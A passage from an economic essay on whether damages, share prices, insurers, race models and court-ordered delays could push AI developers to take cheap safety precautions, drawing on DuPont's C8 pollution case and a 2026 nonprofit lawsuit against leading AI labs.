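For more than six decades, DuPont used a chemical it called C8, also known as PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. C8 escaped into the air, the ground and the local drinking water. Lawsuits later forced the company to hand over internal records, and Shapira and Zingales used thousands of them to reconstruct the costs and benefits as managers saw them at the time. They have posted ten of the documents online, including a memo about a crucial meeting in 1984 and the results of tests on tap water and pregnant workers.

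DuPont's scientists learned in the 1960s that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the company monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two had eye or nostril defects at birth. DuPont moved women out of the unit but did not warn the public. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains and found C8 in it.

DuPont executives met that May to choose between giving up C8, burning it in an incinerator before it could escape, and carrying on as before. Giving it up would have put at risk profits worth about $1.1 billion at the time. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a present value of $18.8 million. They chose to carry on, and the company doubled production.

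Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm, in 1984 dollars. The estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed area and excludes environmental damage. The incinerator would have cost society very little compared with that harm.

DuPont paid much more than that, but much later. In 2005 it agreed to pay a reported $107 million to settle a class action, to finance a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and to pay $16.5 million for withholding information from the federal environmental regulator. In 2017 it settled 3,500 individual lawsuits for $670 million. The total comes to about $1.1 billion. Discounted at the 1984 Treasury bill rate of 9.8%, the payments were worth only about $100 million when the executives met.

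Even if they had known exactly what the company would pay if caught, the incinerator made financial sense only if

π × $100 million > $18.8 million

where π is the chance of being caught and made to pay. The break-even probability is therefore about 19%. If managers thought the chance was lower, polluting without an incinerator was the more profitable choice in prospect, despite the eventual bill of more than a billion dollars.

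The paper argues that the true chance was well below 19%, because DuPont paid so much only after a series of unlikely events. The first victims had a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. His firm paid him a salary throughout nearly 20 years of litigation. DuPont's lawyers had written frank emails without realising that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just started to let people exposed to a hazardous substance claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used $70 million from the class action to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, which led to a study of some 65,000 people that linked C8 to six diseases. For illustration, four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time.

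That calculation probably understates the risk DuPont faced, because it only counts the chance of being caught in exactly the way DuPont was. Without Bilott, another lawyer might have brought a case, and without the emails, the victims might still have won a smaller settlement. But chemical companies did hide a lot. When the regulator offered a partial amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

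DuPont's executives may not have made this calculation. Managers called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", but the 1984 memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales note that the memo left out important findings, and concede that nobody can tell what chance of punishment the executives had in mind. Their study shows that polluting could have been profitable, but it doesn't show that the executives chose it for that reason.

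Interest rates were also unusually high in 1984. Discounted at 5%, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million, though the yearly cost of running an incinerator would have counted for more too. A shorter delay would also have raised the value of the payments. According to the study, if DuPont had paid ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million and the break-even probability would have been 7.4%.

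DuPont could afford the damages, the precaution was cheap and would have delayed nothing, and the company was not competing for a trillion-dollar prize. Liability should work best under these conditions, but it still failed to make DuPont take the precaution. The argument that modest awards can make cheap precautions worth taking therefore depends on victims being able to find the cause of their injuries and sue reasonably soon.

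In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". AI developers could do the same, and Ramakrishnan worries that liability will discourage them from investigating their own models. But unlike the people of Parkersburg, who could not see what was in their water, a chatbot's users can see and save what it writes.

### Judgment after the race

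According to Ramakrishnan, some leading AI researchers and executives expect agents more capable than any human in nearly all fields within the decade. A developer that expects the race to end in three years may expect a judgment on today's decisions to come seven years after the race ends.

A judgment during the race would take money the developer needs for computing power and staff. Losing $10 billion in 2027 could reduce its chance of winning. With a $1 trillion prize, each percentage point lost would cost it another $10 billion in expected value. The same judgment in 2036 would come too late to affect the result, so the developer would lose only the $10 billion.

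How much a developer pays may also depend on whether it wins the race. A developer with a 25% chance of winning might easily be able to pay a $100 billion judgment if it wins, but have only $20 billion left if it loses. Its expected payment would be $40 billion (25% of $100 billion plus 75% of $20 billion), before any reduction for legal doubts or delay. This lets the developer take more risk at its victims' expense, since they would bear most of the loss if it fails.

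Tort doctrine also tends to develop slowly, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, so courts may not have settled what counts as a careless release by the time such a developer expects to have built AGI.

All this matters less if the race has no clear end. If several companies keep competing for decades, a judgment in 2036 would come mid-race, and the developer could still lose its position because of it. Executives who are unsure when the race will end should give some weight to both possibilities.

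### Share prices, lenders and insurers

Supporters of liability can reply that a possible judgment can affect a company before a court issues it. Investors can sell the company's shares on the day somebody files a lawsuit, and an executive who owns shares then loses money immediately, even if the case takes years.

This helps with executives who expect to leave soon, but it does not remove the effects of delay and doubt, because investors discount the judgment too. In the example above, a $100 billion award with a 24% chance of payment in ten years was worth $9.3 billion. If the lawsuit came as a complete surprise, a company worth $1.3 trillion should lose that amount, or about 0.7% of its value. Anthropic gained 15 times as much on 3 December alone. Its share price would fall much further if a jury found against it, but that would happen years after the decision that caused the harm.

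Share prices might fall by more than the expected damages if a lawsuit also hurt a company's reputation. Economists test this with event studies, which compare how a share moved when the news broke with how it would normally have moved that day. They subtract the expected legal costs from the fall and treat the rest as lost reputation. Shapira and Zingales write in their summary of this research that companies' reputations suffer little when they harm third parties rather than people they have contracts with. Shareholders may not mind pollution if it raises profits. OpenAI's valuation rose despite the Hugging Face hack, which fits this pattern, although a lot of other news came out in the same months.

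Investors also cannot react to what they do not know. News of C8 reached the national press only in the early 2000s, and by 2003, 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched press coverage for the senior executives named in the documents and found that reporters had mentioned only one in connection with the scandal, the chief medical officer, whose department the business executives had overruled.

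An accident could even leave a careless developer no worse off relative to its rivals. According to Trout, a serious AI accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. If investors sold every developer's shares, the company responsible and its competitors would all have less money to spend.

Lenders can charge more for new loans without waiting for a verdict. Anthropic can owe Broadcom up to $42 billion before interest under their chip agreement, and one extra percentage point on that much borrowing would cost $420 million a year, long before a judgment in 2036. But secured lenders collect before accident victims do, so they have less reason to worry about lawsuits.

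Insurers can raise prices at the next renewal, often within a year, but for now they have too little at stake to exert much pressure. If OpenAI paid 5% a year for its reported $300 million of AI cover, the premium would be $15 million. Doubling it would cost the company less than four hours' revenue a year.

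## How large liability would have to be to change the choice

A precaution becomes worth taking once the expected liability from skipping it matches the race gain. Ignoring the money that the developer saves, the smallest award that achieves this is

D = ΔP × W × (1 + r)^T / Δq

The award must be larger if skipping adds more to the chance of winning (ΔP), if the prize (W) is bigger or if payment takes longer (T). It can be smaller if skipping adds more to the chance of a paid judgment (Δq). The thresholds below are original arithmetic, not published estimates. They assume that

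- winning is worth $6 trillion, the prize implied by a $1.5 trillion valuation and a 25% chance of winning if a loser would be worthless;
- skipping the precaution adds ten percentage points to the chance of a paid judgment;
- payment comes after ten years, and the developer discounts at 10% a year;
- the developer pays the whole award whether it wins or loses.

| Added chance of winning from skipping | Race gain | Award needed |
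|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $300 billion | $7.8 trillion |
| 0.1 point | $6 billion | $156 billion |
| 0.01 point | $600 million | $16 billion |

No court could collect the first award. It is 38 times the tobacco settlement, six times Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, and about half of the $16 trillion that Friedman gives as the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. The second award is about three-quarters of the tobacco settlement, which the tobacco companies had decades to pay. This award is more than the $132 billion Anthropic held in September 2026, but less than the $237 billion it would have with the proceeds of its share sales. The third award is smaller than BP's $20.8 billion settlement over Deepwater Horizon, and Anthropic could pay it with an eighth of the $132 billion it held in September.

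An accident would have to be very deadly to produce these sums. If a court valued each death at $10 million and doubled the total with punitive damages, a $16 billion award would require about 780 deaths, and a $156 billion award about 7,800. Past mass settlements have paid far less per death, so the number of deaths required could be much higher.

Ten percentage points is also a generous value for Δq. In the earlier example of a disaster whose victims had a 24% chance of collecting, skipping the precaution would have to raise the chance of the disaster by about 42 points to produce it, and few single precautions have that large an effect. A Δq of ten points is more plausible under a negligence rule, because a careful developer may owe nothing even if the disaster happens.

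The next table keeps the gain in the chance of winning at 0.1 point and varies the other inputs. The prizes range from the smallest to the largest implied by a $1.5 trillion valuation under the earlier assumptions.

| Added chance of a paid judgment | Delay | $200 billion prize | $1 trillion prize | $6 trillion prize | $15 trillion prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 years | $32 billion | $161 billion | $966 billion | $2.4 trillion |
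| 1 point | 10 years | $52 billion | $259 billion | $1.6 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| 1 point | 20 years | $135 billion | $673 billion | $4.0 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 10 points | 5 years | $3.2 billion | $16 billion | $97 billion | $242 billion |
| 10 points | 10 years | $5.2 billion | $26 billion | $156 billion | $389 billion |
| 10 points | 20 years | $13 billion | $67 billion | $404 billion | $1.0 trillion |

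Delay affects the necessary award least, with a wait of 20 years instead of five multiplying it by about four. Discounting at 5% instead of 10% would cut every ten-year figure by 37%. The largest prize requires an award 75 times as big as the smallest does. ΔP, which is unmeasured, matters most, because it is 500 times as large for the first precaution as for the third.

Better evidence can substitute for bigger awards. With a $6 trillion prize and a ten-year delay, raising Δq from one percentage point to ten lowers the necessary award from $1.6 trillion to $156 billion. That tenfold increase deters as much as adding punitive damages of nine times the compensatory damages, which is roughly the most the Supreme Court usually allows. Rules that help victims trace an accident and prove carelessness could achieve part of that increase without raising constitutional problems.

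### When a judgment would take the whole company

Any award above $1.5 trillion would take everything from a company worth that much, so only the probability of such a judgment counts.

Suppose that a developer would be worthless if it lost the race, and that taking the precaution removes any risk of a ruinous judgment. With the precaution, the company is worth P × W, its chance of winning multiplied by the prize. Without it, the chance of winning rises to P + ΔP, but there is a chance Δq that a judgment takes everything. Skipping the precaution pays if

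(P + ΔP) × W × (1 − Δq) > P × W

which simplifies to

Δq < ΔP / (P + ΔP)

For a developer with a 25% chance of winning, the limits are:

| Added chance of winning from skipping | Skipping pays if the added chance of ruin is below |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16.7% |
| 0.1 point | 0.4% |
| 0.01 point | 0.04% |

The limits are the same for a $6 trillion prize as for a $60 trillion one, because a bigger prize raises the developer's gain from skipping and its potential loss by the same proportion. A vast prize alone is therefore not enough to make a developer ignore a judgment that would ruin it.

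The first limit also means that the $7.8 trillion award in the earlier table would not change the developer's choice. With the 10% added chance of a judgment assumed there, a developer that gains five points by skipping the precaution would still do better to skip it, even if the judgment would take the whole company. For the two smaller gains, the risk of losing the company is far more than enough to make the precaution worth taking.

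A developer is easier to deter if it would still be worth something after losing the race. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is also consistent with a $4 trillion prize and a company that would be worth $500 billion after losing. The limit for a five-point gain then falls from 16.7% to 11.8%. With a $2 trillion prize and $1 trillion left after losing, it falls to 6.3%.

A developer can prepare for a fixed award by investing a smaller sum now, but delay doesn't reduce the present value of losing the whole company, because the company is expected to grow in the meantime. If investors require a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends, they must expect a company worth $1.5 trillion today to be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years. Discounted at the same 10%, losing $3.9 trillion then is equivalent to losing $1.5 trillion today.

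Delay does help owners who take money out before a judgment. If the company paid its shareholders 4% of its value every year, it would grow by only 6% a year, and after ten years a judgment could take at most 69% of today's value. The limit for a five-point gain would rise from 16.7% to about 24%.

### Models of AI races

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of races in which haste can cause a disaster. Most of these models leave out courts, but several include a penalty much like a ruinous damages award, so they are a useful check on the arithmetic.

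*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level s between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves everyone with nothing.

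If losing is also worth nothing and no team knows its own or any other team's capability, then n teams settle on a safety level of μ/n, capped at one. With two teams and μ at 0.5, safety is 0.25, so the teams accept a 75% chance of disaster even though a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. A winner that causes a disaster is in the same position as a company ruined by a judgment, so the limit derived above should apply. Once adjusted for the risk that a team already runs, that limit also gives a safety level of 0.25.

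The model can also show how much an extra penalty would help. Suppose, as Armstrong and colleagues do not, that a winner that causes a disaster must also pay F times the value of a successful AI. In the case where losing is worth nothing, safety rises to

s = μ/n + F / (1 + F)

up to a maximum of one. In the two-team example, a penalty of a tenth of the prize reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to 66%. A penalty equal to the prize reduces it to 25%, and one of three times the prize eliminates it. With a $6 trillion prize, the three penalties would be $600 billion, $6 trillion and $18 trillion. With five teams instead of two, eliminating the risk would take nine times the prize. All this comes on top of losing everything the AI would have earned, so the money would have to come from somewhere else, such as a deposit that the developer paid in advance.

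In Tan's two-player model, the penalty depends instead on the size of the catastrophe. If the loser gets nothing, the leader will wait as long as is best for society only if it alone owes twice what the catastrophe would cost each player, because the social cost includes both players' losses. If a catastrophe would cost each player $16 trillion, the leader would have to post $32 trillion in collateral. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but thinks the rule could guide regulators on disasters that people would survive. If one would cost each player $50 billion, the collateral would be $100 billion, which Anthropic could probably raise. Tan also proposes reducing the prize. If the leader had to share the proceeds equally with the follower, neither would gain by going first.

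A more detailed model gives a wider range of penalties. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers that each choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins all three. In the main scenario, each devotes half its computing power to this, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they agreed on a single share that maximised their combined value, each would devote only 0.06%, and the chance would fall to 6%.

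They race partly because each ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause the other two. Gan calculates that if each fully accounted for the danger its own research adds, they would use 3.1% of their computing power on capability and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. A penalty equal to the other two companies' losses would have this effect. If each company were worth $1.5 trillion, the penalty would be $3 trillion.

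Slowing a developer to the jointly chosen pace would take a far larger penalty. In the main scenario, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together. A catastrophe would therefore have to cost the developer 33 times the company's value, which means a penalty of about $48 trillion on top of losing the company. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the penalty would be about $9 trillion. Gan's probabilities come from scenarios and forecasts, so these sums are illustrations too. But they suggest that a penalty much smaller than the one needed to end the race could still prevent much of the danger.

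In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how likely a disaster has to be to change whether firms race. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond to their current positions. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable.

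In a simple case of their model, profits grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both keep to a safe pace. Restraint then makes both better off if racing carries more than about a 3% chance of disaster each year. To have the same effect, a ruinous judgment would have to be about that likely. But a judgment would hit only the company responsible, so a follower would have less to fear from the leader's carelessness than it does in the model.

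*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives countries a similar choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under the limit for ruinous judgments, a player with a 25% chance of winning should accept a 15% chance of losing everything only if doing so raises its chance of winning by at least 4.4 percentage points.

In other models, the loss falls only on the developer responsible, as a court judgment would. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only a developer that cuts corners can lose what it has gained, and one that does so half the time runs half the risk of one that always does. The racing game that Fernández Domingos and Han tested on volunteers has a similar rule. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests language models on the same game, specifies that a player who suffers a setback loses everything earned, including the prize.

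The volunteers often chose Unsafe, and some of this risk-taking may have been sensible. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe choice adds only ten percentage points to the risk of ruin. Leaving aside the payments in each round, a player with a 50% chance of winning should make the first Unsafe choice if it raises that chance by more than 5.6 points. Getting half a step ahead in a close race could easily raise it that much.

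### What a month of delay costs

Gan's model can also put a dollar value on lost time. In the main scenario, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. If a developer with a 25% chance of winning fell a month behind, its chance would drop to 23.6%. With a $6 trillion prize, that drop would cost it $83 billion. Any prize it did win would also arrive a month later, which would cost about $12 billion more at a 10% discount rate.

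On these figures, the three gains in the first table correspond to a little over three months of work, about two days and about five hours. A week of extra testing would mean losing a third of a percentage point, or $19 billion. With a 10% added chance of a judgment and a ten-year delay, an award would have to reach roughly $500 billion to make that week worthwhile.

But nobody has observed how much a month's lead is worth. Gan chose the value that makes developers race at the assumed speed despite the assumed danger. If they race that fast with a 75% chance of catastrophe, getting ahead must matter a great deal to them. In Gan's milder scenario, where the chance is 25%, the same reasoning implies that a month's lead improves the odds of winning by only about 1%. A month's delay then costs around $11 billion, and an award of about $65 billion would justify the week of testing. That is still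 very large, but Anthropic could pay it.

### Asking a court for delay

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also want to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own (Nagle, *Just the Docs*). Their only legal claim is under California's unfair competition law, and they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The suit targets future models and would not shut down existing chatbots (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*).

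An order that stopped all five companies for a month would cost each of them much less than $83 billion, because their relative positions would not change. If they had no other rivals, each would reach the prize a month later, which would cost a company worth $1.5 trillion about $12 billion. If developers outside the order had a combined 10% chance of winning, each company with a 25% chance would lose another $12 billion or so. A longer freeze could affect the companies less equally, because none could go beyond its own best model, so the leader would keep its lead and the others could not catch up.

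Florida's request for an order against OpenAI alone is more threatening to OpenAI. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If such an order delayed OpenAI by a month, and OpenAI's position were like that of the developer above, it would lose between $11 billion and $83 billion. After Florida's filing, a spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". One would expect that preference given the size of the loss, though a company might express it for many reasons. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values.

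Court-ordered delay avoids several weaknesses of damages. The developer bears the loss at once, so an $83 billion loss from a month's halt deters as much as an equally likely award of about $215 billion ten years away. Delay also works on a developer that could not pay an award or has insured against one. And a judge need not know what winning is worth, because the developer loses time, which is also what it gained by skipping the precaution. Skipping a week of testing leaves the developer worse off on average if it raises the chance of a month-long halt by more than about 23 percentage points, whether winning is worth $200 billion or $15 trillion.

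The threat of an injunction can make a developer more careful only if the order would come before the race ends and would be less likely if the developer had taken care. The nonprofits' suit meets the first condition better than the second, since it would stop all five companies however careful each had been. It would better meet the second if a company could get the order lifted by showing that its models were safe. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development* reports that the plaintiffs want the suspension to last until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. A developer that could prove this sooner than its rivals would gain a lead through safety research. The nonprofits also support strict liability, so they evidently do not see an injunction as a replacement for damages.

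A freeze would also be hard to police. Phil Aronyanu, who runs one of the plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it would require government inspections and the power to halt prohibited work, as well as a ban on releasing models. Gan notes that a developer could improve its odds by secretly continuing its work while the others complied. In the main scenario, a secret month of progress would be worth about $86 billion to a developer with a 25% chance of winning. If the court had a 50% chance of catching the developer, a fine would have to exceed $172 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A judge can also jail executives who defy an order, a threat that does not depend on what the company can pay.
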